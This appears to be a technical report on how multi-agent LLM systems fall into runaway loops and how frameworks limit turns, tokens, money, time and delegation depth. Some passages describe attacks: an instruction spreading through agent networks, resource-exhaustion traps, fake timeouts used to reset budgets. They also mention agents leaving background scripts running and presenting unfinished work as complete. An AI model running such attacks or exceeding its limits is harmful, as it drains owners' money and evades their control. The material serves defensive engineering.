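CORBA's agents had no task to finish and could exchange messages for as long as the experiment lasted. Limiting each of ten agents to 20 model calls would cap the attack at 200 calls, but it wouldn't protect the group's work. When every agent received every message, CORBA reached its peak in about two turns, and a useful limit has to be higher than that. The agents would use their remaining turns to follow the attacker's instruction and then stop.

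Limiting how many times a message can be forwarded could protect some agents, depending on the shape of the network. With a limit of two transfers, an attack that enters at one end of a ten-agent chain affects two more agents but not the other seven. In a star network, where every agent connects to a central one, two transfers are enough to affect every agent. The limit also has to cover every route. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, points out that filtering one message achieves little if the same effect can arrive another way, such as through a shared file.

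### Wasting a scammer's tokens

*Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes using resource exhaustion against scammers whose agents write to victims. A defender could reply with a harmless but endless task and make the scammer pay for the work. Their system, TokenTrap, guesses from the conversation how the scammer's agents are organised and picks a suitable task. All the tasks are based on a request to connect the Riemann hypothesis to a problem in physics.

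The researchers ran three agent structures for 50 rounds each, all using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, a single agent wrote a solution, found fatal flaws in it and rewrote it. In the second, a supervisor combined the work of two workers and an auditor rejected the result. In the third, three equal agents had to agree but had incompatible standards.

| Structure | Model calls | Total tokens | Tokens per call | Minutes |
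|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50 | 1,333,546 | 26,671 | 98 |
| Supervisor, two workers, auditor | 200 | 866,520 | 4,333 | 52 |
| Flat group of three | 150 | 304,447 | 2,030 | 19 |

The single agent made the fewest calls but used the most tokens. Its total grows slowly at first, reaching only 6,976 tokens after five rounds, then faster because each request includes the earlier solutions and criticisms. From round 15 onward, every call fills the model's context window of 32,768 tokens, so the total grows at a constant rate. Those last 36 calls account for nearly 90% of the tokens.

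The flat group's curve is almost straight from the beginning. Its agents pass on only the latest objection, so every round uses about the same number of tokens, between 5,023 and 7,251. The supervisor's team also keeps little history, but it makes four calls per round and its agents exchange longer drafts. Its rounds use between 9,393 and 70,666 tokens.

Differences in how much history the structures keep seem to affect token use more than whether the structure is a flat group or a single agent. When Xing and colleagues sent a generic request to continue for 50 rounds and kept the full history, each structure used about 1.3 million tokens in its comparison run. If each member of the flat group filled its context window on every call, a single round would use about 98,000 tokens, 16 times the measured average.

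Xing and colleagues' headline result is that TokenTrap multiplied token use by 2,487 for the single agent, 1,616 for the supervisor's team and 568 for the flat group. The baseline is a single reply of 536 tokens, so running for 50 rounds accounts for much of the increase. Compared with the generic request, TokenTrap used 2% more tokens with the single agent, a third fewer with the supervisor's team and three-quarters fewer with the flat group.

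In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the strict auditor with a cooperative one and let it mark the work as approved. The team finished in one round and used 8,217 tokens instead of about 920,000. Similar changes ended the single agent's work within two rounds on average and the flat group's in one. Cooperation alone was not enough to end the loops. In a preliminary run, cooperative agents with no agreed way to mark the work as finished still continued for at least 50 rounds.

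TokenTrap's main weakness as a weapon against scammers is that the researchers themselves wrote the instructions for the auditor that never approves and the three agents that can never agree. A real scammer would write those instructions, and the defender could only send messages. Xing and colleagues didn't test TokenTrap on a real scam operation, and they acknowledge that a scammer could limit turns or drop unprofitable conversations.

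The defender also needs limits, partly in case the other side turns out to be legitimate. In one test, the researchers set limits of five rounds, 4,000 tokens and 60 seconds. The token limit alone would have stopped the supervisor's team and the flat group after one round, and the single agent by the fifth round.

Even a full 50 rounds, or 1.33 million tokens, would cost a scammer only 13 to 67 cents at the late-2026 prices of the cheapest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, depending on how many of the tokens are output.

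## How frameworks specify turn limits and budgets

A developer who writes "at most ten turns" has not fully specified a limit. The ten turns could be for one agent or a whole team, and the count could start again with every new message. A complete specification settles five things:

- what the host counts
- the scope, meaning the stretch of work over which the host counts before it starts again from zero
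- the default, which applies if nobody sets a value
- what happens when a run reaches the limit
- whether other agents that the run starts share the limit

A small difference in how a framework counts turns can change the outcome of a run. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code, lets developers cap the number of turns. In September 2026, Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* described this cap as counting only turns in which Claude uses a tool. By November, Anthropic was telling developers to allow one more turn for the final text reply.

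In the test-fixing example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude uses tools in three turns and reports the fix in a fourth. A limit of three turns would be enough under the September description, but under the November description the run would end with an error after Claude fixed the tests and before it reported the fix. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed the software or corrected the description.

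### Defaults in 2026

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents, while Codex is a finished coding agent. OpenAI also offers Multi-agent, a beta feature that runs a model's subagents on OpenAI's servers. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, such as calling a model or running a tool.

| Setting | What it counts | Scope | Default | At the limit | Other agents |
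|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.16.0, turns | Turns | One run | 10 | Exception or prepared answer | Share the count after a handoff |
| LangGraph, recursion limit | Graph steps | One run of the graph | 25 | Error | Share the count if they are steps in the same graph |
| Anthropic Agent SDK, turns | Turns | One request | No limit | Error result | A subagent's whole run is one tool call |
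| Anthropic Agent SDK, money | Dollars | One conversation | No limit | Error result | Share the budget |
| Strands Agents | Turns, total tokens or output tokens | One call to the agent | No limit | Stops before the next model call | Have separate limits |
| OpenAI Multi-agent | Subagents active at once | The whole tree of agents | 3 | No more can be active | All descendants count |
| Codex, June 2026 | Open agent threads and depth | One session | 6 threads, depth 1 | No more threads or deeper levels | All count |

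The OpenAI SDK has a default limit of ten turns, which OpenAI kept in version 0.16.0 but let developers switch off, according to the release notes of May 7, 2026. The SDK had reached version 0.26.0 by November 24 (OpenAI, 2026). LangGraph's default limit is 25, according to LangChain's July reference page *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, and researchers used the same default in an experiment published in October. LangChain released the latest version, *langgraph 1.2.24*, on November 20. Because new versions come out so often, setting a limit explicitly is safer than relying on the default.

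Three other frameworks had different defaults in their 2025 documentation, though these defaults may have changed since. Google's Agent Development Kit allowed 500 model calls per run, but its loop agent, which repeats a sequence of steps, had no limit on repetitions unless the developer set one. CrewAI limited each agent to 20 iterations and disabled delegation. AutoGen, the predecessor of Microsoft's Agent Framework, let a group chat run indefinitely unless the developer supplied a stopping condition.

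The defaults matter most when a developer moves an agent between frameworks. An agent that stopped after ten turns in OpenAI's SDK has no limit in Anthropic's unless the developer adds one. Having no default makes some sense for coding agents, which often need long runs, but Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in production. Hou and colleagues warn that a limit in the code may not cover the path that repeats.

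### Turns and graph steps

A turn limit stops an agent however plausible its reasons for continuing are, and it also stops loops caused by faults in the host. OpenAI's Agents SDK had such a fault before version 0.15.0. If the developer required an answer in a fixed format and the model refused the request, the host called the model again until the run reached its turn limit. With the default setting, one refusal could use up ten turns. OpenAI fixed this on May 1, 2026 by reporting refusals as a separate error. Six days later, it released an option to remove the turn limit. Without the fix, a run with no limit could have continued for as long as the model kept refusing.

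A turn limit doesn't restrict the size of a turn. A model may read 2,000 tokens in one turn and 200,000 in another, or request a dozen searches in a single turn. A turn may also contain another agent's entire run. If a manager agent with a limit of ten turns calls a specialist once in each turn, and the specialist is allowed ten turns per call, the manager makes 10 model calls and the specialist makes up to 100, although neither exceeds its limit.

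LangGraph's limit is harder to interpret. A developer using the name nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, asked on LangChain's forum whether it counted model calls or something else. The answer was that it counts supersteps. In a superstep, LangGraph runs every step of the graph that is ready, in parallel if there are several. A basic agent alternates between a model step and a tool step, then finishes with a model step that contains the answer. If it uses tools k times, then

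supersteps = 2k + 1

LangGraph's default limit of 25 steps therefore allows 12 rounds of tool use and an answer. OpenAI's default of ten turns allows nine rounds and an answer, only three rounds fewer. However, LangGraph counts a superstep as one step even when five agents run in it at once, so the limit is a poor measure of how much work a graph with many parallel agents does.

A developer may also not get the limit they set. The July reference page describes a minimum of 25 for the recursion limit, because a lower value would break valid runs. The software rejects anything lower and uses the next configured value or the default, so a developer who enters 10 would get a much higher limit.

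LangChain's troubleshooting page suggests looking for a cycle when a graph hits the limit unexpectedly. It also says that a complex graph may reach the limit naturally, and shows how to raise it to 1,000. The error is the same in both cases, so the developer has to look at what the agent was doing to tell which one occurred. Raising the limit to 1,000 without checking would let a genuine loop run 40 times longer.

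*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often agents reach such limits when their tools break. The researchers ran two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in three agent frameworks and introduced faults into the tools' results, in a mix based on problem reports from 1,774 public MCP projects. Most of the faults were permanent, so retrying the same call would not help. Every run had a limit of 3,000 seconds, plus a limit of 40 turns in OpenAI's SDK, 25 supersteps in LangGraph or 40 rounds in the third framework.

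Only about 30 of the 450 runs with faults failed to finish, including runs that crashed or timed out as well as those that reached a turn limit. The faults had a much larger effect on the quality of the answers. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, with unfinished runs counted as zero. Most agents with broken tools stopped by themselves and gave a bad answer, which a turn limit cannot prevent. The experiment covers only 25 tasks and two fairly old models, so newer agents, which can work for longer, may behave differently.

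### Stop phrases and completion signals

A stop phrase, like "approve" in Microsoft's slogan example, can save money by ending the conversation before the agents use all their turns. But it doesn't cap the number of turns, and the host can treat a refusal that contains the phrase as approval.

A field with fixed values, such as "approved" or "revise", lets the reviewer discuss approval without accidentally ending the chat. The reviewer can still choose "revise" every time, which would keep the chat going.

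AutoGen's termination conditions can be combined with "and" or "or". A chat that ends after ten messages or on a reviewer's approval can't run past ten messages. Requiring both removes that limit, because an unsatisfied reviewer can keep the chat going after the tenth message.

The host also needs a rule for an agent that stops without giving the expected signal. Codex has an experimental feature that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet and requires each to report its result exactly once. If a subagent exits without a report, Codex marks that row with an error, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. GitHub's autopilot mode instead prompts the agent to continue. Codex's rule may lose work that a subagent finished but didn't report, but a missing report can't start a loop.

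Agents can also exchange messages without triggering model calls. In OpenAI's Multi-agent beta, sending a message adds it to the recipient's queue, while assigning a follow-up task starts a new turn. If a writer agent thanks a reviewer agent in an ordinary message, the reviewer doesn't have to answer. This removes one common cause of loops in which agents keep exchanging pleasantries, though the model still chooses which action to use and could keep assigning follow-up tasks.

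### Time limits

Unlike a turn limit or a token budget, a time limit covers tools that never respond. Such silent drops made up 1,217 of the 14,829 failures in the problem reports that Iannillo and colleagues classified, so the researchers needed their 3,000-second limit as well as turn limits.

Developers can set a time limit for a single tool call or for the whole run. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, they can choose to have a tool raise an exception when it takes too long. A limit on each call prevents one broken search from using up the run's time, but an agent can call a slow tool again. A limit on the whole run covers those repeated calls.

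OpenAI's sample code for Multi-agent shows how easily a developer could omit both kinds of limit. The TypeScript and Python versions keep calling the model as long as its agents request tools, with no maximum number of passes. The Go version limits the whole program to four minutes. The samples only compare two proposals, so the loop will normally be short. If a developer reuses the TypeScript or Python version for a harder task, the loop will still depend on the model to stop it.

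A job split among many agents can run for a long time even if each agent has a time limit. In June 2026, each worker in Codex's spreadsheet feature had a default limit of 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes. Processing 500 rows, six at a time, takes 84 rounds, or 42 hours if every worker uses its full 30 minutes.

Time limits are also a poor way to control cost when agents work quickly. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report made 15,000 calls in under an hour, so a one-hour limit would not have stopped it. At a steady rate, even a five-minute limit would have allowed at least 1,250 calls and $4,000 in charges. A limit on the agent also may not stop programs it has started, such as the two background scripts that Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos*.

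### Token and money budgets

Unlike a turn limit, a budget accounts for the size of each call. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* lets developers limit the total tokens or only the output tokens in one call to an agent. An output limit would catch an attack that makes the agent write filler but would do little against a search tool that returns padded pages.

A limit on total tokens includes both input and output but doesn't account for differences in price. In the earlier example of a 50-call run on Claude Fable 5.2, caching cut the cost of input by a factor of sixteen, but a token limit would stop the run at the same point with or without caching.

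A dollar limit reflects the price. If the owner allows $1 for input in that example, the run exceeds it on call 15 without caching and on call 68 with full caching. A fault that disables caching would therefore stop the run much earlier, which could interrupt useful work but would also keep the owner from paying the uncached price for all 50 calls.

Anthropic calculates spending from the token usage returned with each model response, so other costs, such as the DN42 agent's rented servers, may not count toward the limit. A developer who wants one budget for everything has to add those charges separately.

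Anthropic's host checks total spending only after a response arrives, so that response can take spending over the limit. Subagents that are still running can add more before the host stops them. If sixteen subagents each finish one more response costing 50 cents, spending could exceed a $10 budget by $8, plus any excess from the response that reached the limit. Anthropic advises developers to leave room for this.

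Anthropic's spending limit is broader than its turn limit in two ways. The spending total carries over between messages in a conversation, whereas the turn count restarts if a message is waiting when a run reaches its turn limit. The total also includes spending by subagents. In Claude Code 2.1.217 or later, once the total reaches the limit, the host starts no more subagents and stops those running in the background.

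Strands Agents applies its limits to each call to an agent separately and resets the counters at the next call. This suits an agent that answers separate questions from different customers, but it is less suitable for a writing agent that a program calls once per draft, because every new draft gets a full budget.

A developer who builds a custom budget also has to add up the right usage records. In Anthropic's SDK, the basic record covers only the main agent, while a separate record covers the main agent and all its subagents. A program that adds up the basic records could report a low total while dozens of subagents continue to run up costs.

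### Depth and number of agents

A framework can limit the depth of the delegation tree, the number of agents active at once, or the total number of agents a run may start. The first two limits don't directly cap the total.

The Codex defaults of June 2026 limited how deeply agents could nest and how many could work at once, but not the total number started. A depth of one let the first agent start subagents, but those subagents couldn't start their own. OpenAI warned that a higher value could turn broad instructions into repeated fan-out. A separate setting limited open threads to six, but the first agent could start another subagent whenever one finished. Given enough time, both settings would allow the 826 child tasks in the reported $78,000 case.

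By September, OpenAI had renamed the thread limit, and its documentation left the default to Codex and no longer listed a depth setting. In June, Codex had started subagents only when the user explicitly asked, but in September it could also do so when instructed by a project or a skill. Whoever wrote an installed skill can therefore cause fan-out that the user did not request.

OpenAI's Multi-agent beta allows three active subagents by default across the whole tree, not counting the first agent. It has no fixed limit on depth or on the total number. The limit therefore controls the rate of spending:

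maximum spending by subagents = number active at once × spending per agent per minute × minutes

A limit on the number of active agents also limits cost when combined with a time limit, as long as the developer can cap what one agent spends per minute. Three subagents that each spend at most 10 cents per minute can cost up to $18 in an hour, or $432 if they run all day. A limit on the total number of agents, such as the 1,000 per run in Claude Code's dynamic workflows, eventually stops new agents from starting, but each agent still needs its own limit.

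### An error, a final answer or a pause

When a run reaches a limit, the simplest response is an exception, an error that interrupts the program. This prevents the program from treating an unfinished job as finished, but useful work may be lost. In the LangGraph forum question, nirgi wanted to stop an agent shortly before the limit because the error prevented the program from receiving the agent's partial answer.

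When a run reaches its limit, Anthropic's SDK returns an error result that includes the cost so far and a session ID, which the developer can use to continue the conversation later. The result doesn't include a final answer. For a single request, the SDK also raises an exception, which stops any script that doesn't handle it. A program that restarts the job after every such exception could create a new loop outside the limited one.

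A host can instead return a final answer. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a handler that replaces the exception with text the developer wrote in advance, such as a statement that the agent could not finish within the turn limit. This uses no further tokens. The developer can also keep the text out of the conversation history so that it doesn't influence a later run.

In CrewAI's 2025 documentation, an agent that reaches its iteration limit must instead give its best answer. That answer draws on the work so far, so it may be useful to the user if the agent has already run 20 searches. But the model may present an incomplete result as complete, and another agent may receive it without any sign that a limit cut the work short. The host should therefore add its own marker to a forced answer to show that the run reached a limit. It also has to reserve enough of the budget for the extra model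 call that produces the answer.

Pausing for human approval lets the owner judge whether the work is worth continuing. OpenAI's SDK can pause a run when a tool needs approval, save its state and resume it later. A host could use the same approach for budgets by requesting approval to spend more. The agent makes no model calls while it waits, but the provider may discard the cached context. If it does, resuming a run with 100,000 tokens of history on Fable 5.2 would cost $0.80 for input instead of $0.02.

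Rejecting a tool call doesn't necessarily stop the run. When a person or rule rejects a call in Anthropic's SDK, Claude is told about the rejection and typically tries another approach or reports that it can't proceed. Ten rejections could therefore lead to ten more model calls. A pause for approval also needs somebody to respond. If Codex runs without a user present, an action that requires new approval fails, and the error goes back to the agent or program that assigned the work.

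An error or a partial answer labeled as incomplete is usually more practical than a pause when a job runs unattended. A pause wastes less work if the job is expensive and its owner is nearby. But asking for approval doesn't guarantee restraint, as Branden Jenkins's $1,000 weekend shows.

### A specification for the writer and reviewer

The slogan example needs several limits because each kind misses something. Suppose one host runs both agents and its developer writes the following specification.

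| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Normal end | The reviewer sets its verdict to "approved" |
| Model calls | 10, counting both agents and all retries |
| Money | $0.50, including search fees |
| Time | 5 minutes for the job and 30 seconds per search |
| Scope | The whole job, including later messages about the same slogan |
| Other agents | Neither agent can start any |
| At a limit | The host stops both agents and shows the owner the latest slogan, marked "not approved", with the reviewer's last objection |

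The developer also wants to avoid going over the budget, so the host checks before each model call that

money spent + (input tokens × input rate) + (maximum output tokens × output rate) ≤ budget

This requires the host to count the input in advance and limit the length of the reply, here to 400 tokens including any reasoning. Before a search, the host makes the same check with the search fee.

Now suppose the two agents have incompatible instructions. The reviewer requires the slogan to state the car's range in kilometres, but the writer isn't allowed to use numbers. Both agents run on Fable 5.2 without caching. Each starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the owner's request. The writer makes one search, which costs one cent and adds 5,000 tokens to the shared conversation. Each reply adds another 200 tokens.

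| Call | Agent | What happens | Input tokens | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writer | Searches for rival slogans | 2,000 | $0.034 |
| 2 | Writer | Proposes a first slogan | 7,200 | $0.100 |
| 3 | Reviewer | Rejects it because the range is missing | 7,400 | $0.167 |
| 4 | Writer | Adds that the car goes "further" | 7,600 | $0.236 |
| 5 | Reviewer | Rejects it because there is no figure | 7,800 | $0.306 |
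| 6 | Writer | Tries another phrase for a long range | 8,000 | $0.378 |
| 7 | Reviewer | Rejects it for the same reason | 8,200 | $0.452 |

The eighth call would have 8,400 input tokens, which cost 6.7 cents, and up to 400 output tokens, which cost up to 1.6 cents. This could bring the total to 53.5 cents, so the host doesn't make the call. Instead, it shows the owner the third slogan and the reviewer's objection. The owner can see from these that another draft won't help unless one of the instructions changes.

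If the host checked spending only after each response, as Anthropic's does, it would make the eighth call and spend $0.527 in total. The run would end with a fourth slogan from the writer that nobody had reviewed.

The limit on calls looks unnecessary in this trace, but it becomes important if the developer switches to a cheaper model. At $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the seven calls and the search would cost about 1.5 cents, so the agents could argue for a long time before spending 50 cents. The ten-call limit would stop them after three more calls. The time limit would matter if a search or model call failed to return.

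If the owner removes the requirement for a figure and allows another $0.50, the host should raise the limit to $1 and keep the existing spending total. Resetting the total to zero would hide the cost of the first attempt and let a series of small extensions add up to an amount the owner never considered.

### Agents with separate hosts

This specification works because one host makes every model call. If the writer runs on an advertising agency's host and the reviewer on the client's, each host can count only its own calls. To limit the whole exchange, the two hosts would have to share a counter or pass one along with their messages.

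Internet routers solve a similar problem with a hop limit. Each packet of data carries a number. Every router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. A packet caught in a loop therefore cannot circulate forever, even though no router tracks its whole route.

MCP's November 2025 revision set no turn limit or budget. It recommended time limits for requests and a limit on repeated rounds when a server asks the host's model to use tools, but it let developers choose the number of rounds. The host can count the tool calls it makes, but it can't count the steps taken inside a tool that runs another agent, whether openly or secretly.

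The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents with different owners assign each other tasks. Version 0.3 defined states such as "working", "completed" and "input required", so an agent could report that a task was over. It did not define a counter for how many agents a task had passed through.

Both protocols let developers attach extra data to messages, so the agency and its client could include a hop count. But the count would work only if both hosts updated and obeyed it. A malicious host could reset it, and a careless one could start a new task without copying it. Each owner therefore still needs a local limit on what a single outside party can make its agent spend.

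## Why a limit can exist and still miss the loop

A limit stops a loop only if every trip round the loop counts towards it. If a writer agent keeps calling a reviewer agent as a tool, a limit on the writer's turns will stop the loop, but a limit on the reviewer's turns won't, because the reviewer's count restarts from zero with each call.

Hou and colleagues apply a similar test to code. In their analysis, a limit covers a loop if it constrains either the decision to run another iteration or a section of the program that contains the whole loop. A loop counts as uncovered if its limit is missing, weak, disabled, ineffective or bypassed.

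### Limits that multiply

Suppose an editor agent delegates to a writer, and the writer delegates to a fact-checker. Each agent has a limit of ten turns per run, and the editor and writer delegate on every turn.

| Agent | Runs | Turns per run | Total turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Writer | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Fact-checker | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Together they take 1,110 turns, although no run exceeds its limit. With a limit of L turns at each of d levels, the maximum is

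turns = L + L² + … + L^d

A fourth level would raise the maximum to 11,110. With three levels, halving the limit to five turns would cut it to 155.

An agent usually needs its last turn to give an answer. If the editor and writer each delegate nine times per run and then answer, the total is 10 + 90 + 810 = 910 turns, and no run ends in an error that might alert the owner.

The editor's limit guarantees that the work will end, but it is a poor guide to the cost. With the values used earlier (2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per turn), a ten-turn run uses 65,000 input tokens, which cost 52 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 without caching. The 111 runs in the table total 7.2 million input tokens, or about $58.

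Liu (2026) uses *λ_A*, a mathematical language for describing agents, to prove that a loop limited to n passes ends within n passes if every model call and tool call inside it also ends. If one of those tool calls runs another agent, that agent needs an effective limit too.

Liu also gives a maximum cost of n times the cost of the most expensive call. This formula is slightly too low for agents that delegate, because it counts only one call per pass, and a delegating agent makes a model call and then also runs another agent. For the three agents above, the formula gives 1,000 turns and leaves out the 110 that the editor and writer take.

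If the fact-checker can call the editor, the turn limits no longer guarantee that the process will end. Each agent could call the other on its first turn, and each call would start a new run with its own turn count. The chain could grow forever without any run reaching its second turn. A limit on the chain's depth or a single turn count shared by all runs would stop it.

A depth limit can still allow thousands of agents. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives default limits of five levels of depth and five active children per agent. If every agent used its full allowance, 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents could be active at once, unless another limit applied. With a maximum depth of two, the most would be 30.

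### Sharing one count

A count shared by the whole tree of agents avoids this multiplication, but developers often have to connect it themselves. Pydantic's *multi agent applications*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, recommends passing the parent agent's usage record to each delegated run so that the delegate's usage counts towards the parent's total. If the developer omits this argument, the agents can still work normally, but the parent's total won't include the delegate's usage.

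A reply in the LangChain forum thread *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?* suggests a counter that the parent increases each time it calls a subagent. Once the count reaches its maximum, the program blocks further calls. The parent can still keep trying to call subagents, so it needs a turn limit of its own. The counter also misses any agents that the subagents start, unless the subagents use it too.

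Usage figures can also be incomplete. According to a reply on the forum of Cursor, which makes coding software, the figures from its developer toolkit leave out tokens used by subagents, although Cursor bills for them normally (*In SDK, sub agent token calculation*). A budget based on these figures would work in a test with one agent but fail once that agent began to delegate to subagents. Cursor's administration interface for teams reports the missing usage.

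Agents that work at the same time can overspend even a complete, shared budget. Suppose $1 remains and two subagents each want to make an 80-cent call. If both check the balance before either records its spending, both calls go ahead and the total comes to $1.60. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this fault in a Python program, which exceeded its budget in all 30 trials. When a lock let only one agent at a time check and update the balance, the program stayed within budget in all 30.

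### Counters that start again

Suppose the writer's search tool is permanently broken. The writer tries it in different ways for ten turns, reaches its limit and stops with an error. An outer script treats the error as a temporary fault and restarts the job with the counter at zero. Each run stays within the ten-turn limit, but nothing limits the number of runs. If the script allowed only three restarts, the job would end after at most 40 turns.

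The number of tokens the writer reads across these restarts depends on what else the host resets. If each run starts with an empty history, the writer reads 650,000 tokens over ten runs of ten turns. It also loses the record that the search tool is broken, so it will probably try the tool again. If the host keeps the history and resets only the counter, the writer reads 5.15 million tokens over the same 100 turns, the same as in one long run.

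Strands Agents restarts its counters with each call. When a call reaches a limit, the message history remains usable, so the program can call the agent again and continue from there. This helps a developer resume an interrupted job, but a program that does it automatically gives the agent a fresh allowance each time while the history keeps growing.

An attacker can exploit such resets by causing interruptions on purpose. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each part of a task a token allowance that the host can grant only once. Restarting the work or renaming the agent doesn't renew the allowance. Before the task begins, the host also sets aside part of the total budget for recovery. All interrupted parts share this reserve, which can't be refilled, and a fixed number of recovery attempts.

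The researchers tested the design on tasks such as airline and retail customer service. In one attack, they inserted up to four false timeout errors per task. With four errors, the protected agent, running on Qwen3.8-Flash, used about 207,000 tokens, only 5% fewer than the 218,000 used by an unprotected one. Four errors can't sustain a long loop, and both agents had a maximum number of steps, so this was a weak test of protection against endless restarts.

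The recovery reserve made a larger difference to task completion. Across all levels of the timeout attack, the protected agent completed 55% of its tasks with the reserve and 31% without it. Forbidding every restart would prevent resets more simply, but these results suggest that it would leave many tasks unfinished that the agent could have completed.

### A survey of 6,549 agent projects

Hou and colleagues searched for uncovered loops in 6,549 Python projects on GitHub containing 33.4 million lines of code. They included only projects with at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves.

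Many agent loops don't look like loops in the code. A LangGraph developer may declare that a model step leads to a tool step and that the tool step leads back, while an AutoGen developer may just put two agents in a group chat. The analyser therefore first translates the code into a common set of facts about model calls, tool calls, stored messages, decisions and limits. It uses built-in information about eight frameworks to add connections the code leaves implicit.

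The analyser uses these facts to draw the graph described earlier, then looks for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other. It ignores exits while doing this, because an exit affects whether a loop will stop, not whether it exists. After finding the loops, it checks whether a limit covers each one that is costly or grows state.

This process produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then read the relevant code for ambiguous cases. It could dismiss candidates but not add any, and 74 reports remained. Two of the researchers inspected each report independently, agreed on 94.6% of them, and then discussed the rest. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

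| Pattern | Failures | Share | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 25.0% | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 23.5% | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn limit | 14 | 20.6% | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 13.2% | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 | 10.3% | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 7.4% | 4 |

LangGraph accounted for 23 of the failures and AutoGen for 22. The rest were in LlamaIndex (6), LangChain's older agent runner (5), CrewAI (4), OpenAI's Agents SDK (4), Google's Agent Development Kit (3) and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel (1). These counts don't show which framework is safest, because Hou and colleagues don't report how many of the 6,549 projects use each one.

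LangGraph and OpenAI's SDK have default limits, and the analyser counts a default as coverage if it applies to the loop. Failures in projects that use these frameworks therefore show that a default may not apply to the code that repeats.

### A loop inside one model call

One of the confirmed failures is in bisheng, an open-source project that can use models from several providers. It has a wrapper, code that gives all these models the same interface. When the rest of the program requests a reply from a Moonshot model, the wrapper calls the model and checks why it stopped generating text.

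If the model stopped to request a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a tool message to the history and calls the model again. This repeats for as long as the model's replies contain tool requests. The code's "break" instruction only ends the processing of tool requests in one reply. The outer loop continues, with no maximum number of calls or time limit.

The rest of the program treats all of this as a single model call. If an agent with a limit of ten turns used the wrapper, the wrapper could call the model 200 times during the first turn. A developer could read the agent's settings, find a sensible limit and have no reason to suspect a problem.

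The NVIDIA assistant described earlier may have a similar gap. Its retry loop is inside one function, and the form of that function suggests it runs as a single step of a LangGraph graph. If so, LangGraph's limit would count all the retries as one step.

### How far to trust the survey

Six of the 74 reports were false alarms. The loops were real, but the researchers found limits that the analyser had missed, such as a counter outside the loop or a default of three iterations. Liu had the same problem when checking agents' configuration files. Only 54% of the warnings were correct when the checker read the configuration alone, compared with 96% to 100% when it also read the Python code, so a missing setting is weak evidence that there is no limit.

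Hou and colleagues also found seven failures that their analyser missed. They ran two other methods, OpenAI's Codex and direct questions to GPT-5.5, and checked 239 places that only those methods had flagged. However, they ran this comparison only on the 264 projects where the analyser had already found candidates, not on the other 6,285, so the true number of missed failures could be much higher.

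The model-based filter can also miss real failures. The analyser found the same 340 candidates every time, but three runs of the filter with GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. With three other models, the filter kept between 41 and 54. A developer checking one project would be safer reading all the candidates without the filter. Across the whole survey, that would have meant reviewing 272 false alarms to find the 68 failures.

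Forty-seven projects are 0.7% of the total, but this is not an estimate of how often agents fail. The analyser misses some defects, a project with one star may have no users, and a defective loop may never run away. The researchers confirmed the failures by inspecting code. They list API costs as a likely effect of 65 of them, but they don't show that anyone lost money.

Some loops also don't appear in any one project's code. The relay between Ash and Flux depended on an instruction someone typed into a chat, and a writer and reviewer with different owners form a loop only when their hosts exchange messages.

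Some of the missing evidence of harm comes from Khan, who searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and collected 63 confirmed reports of unplanned spending. The largest loss a user reported was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days because a fault in Claude Code made it compact the conversation repeatedly.

The full catalogue has 110 entries, because it also includes requests for budget features and admissions by developers that such features are missing. Khan attributes 27 entries to retry loops and 11 to delegation, but two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the causes. Khan looked for projects and issues that mentioned budget problems, so the catalogue can't show how common those problems are. It does show that missing or misplaced limits have cost people money, though mostly in modest amounts.

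### Limits in tool servers

Zhang and colleagues looked for safeguards in the programs that supply agents with tools. They searched 3,830 public code repositories of MCP servers and related software for terms that suggest a limit, such as a maximum number of steps. Two researchers checked every match and found a working safeguard in 71 repositories, or 1.9%.

That figure is far too low, because the researchers had typically collected only one file from each repository. They then chose 100 repositories at random and searched all the code in the 95 that were still public. Seventeen had a verified safeguard, and the first search had missed 16 of them. This suggests that about 12% to 27% of such repositories have one.

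Nine of the 95 limited repetition, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited input size and one limited cost. Some had more than one of these safeguards, but none had all four. These numbers may overstate the protection against runaway loops, since a limit on requests per minute slows a loop without ending it. However, the audit could not detect limits that an operator sets outside the code when installing the server.

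There is a strong objection to treating the other 78 repositories as defective. An ordinary tool server has access only to the requests it receives, not to how often the host will resend its results to the model, what the model charges or how much the owner is willing to spend. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit closed Zhang and colleagues' report of the problem on the grounds that the host is responsible for limiting what goes back into the model's context. Zhang and colleagues also place the main control in the host, although responsibility for budgets remains disputed.

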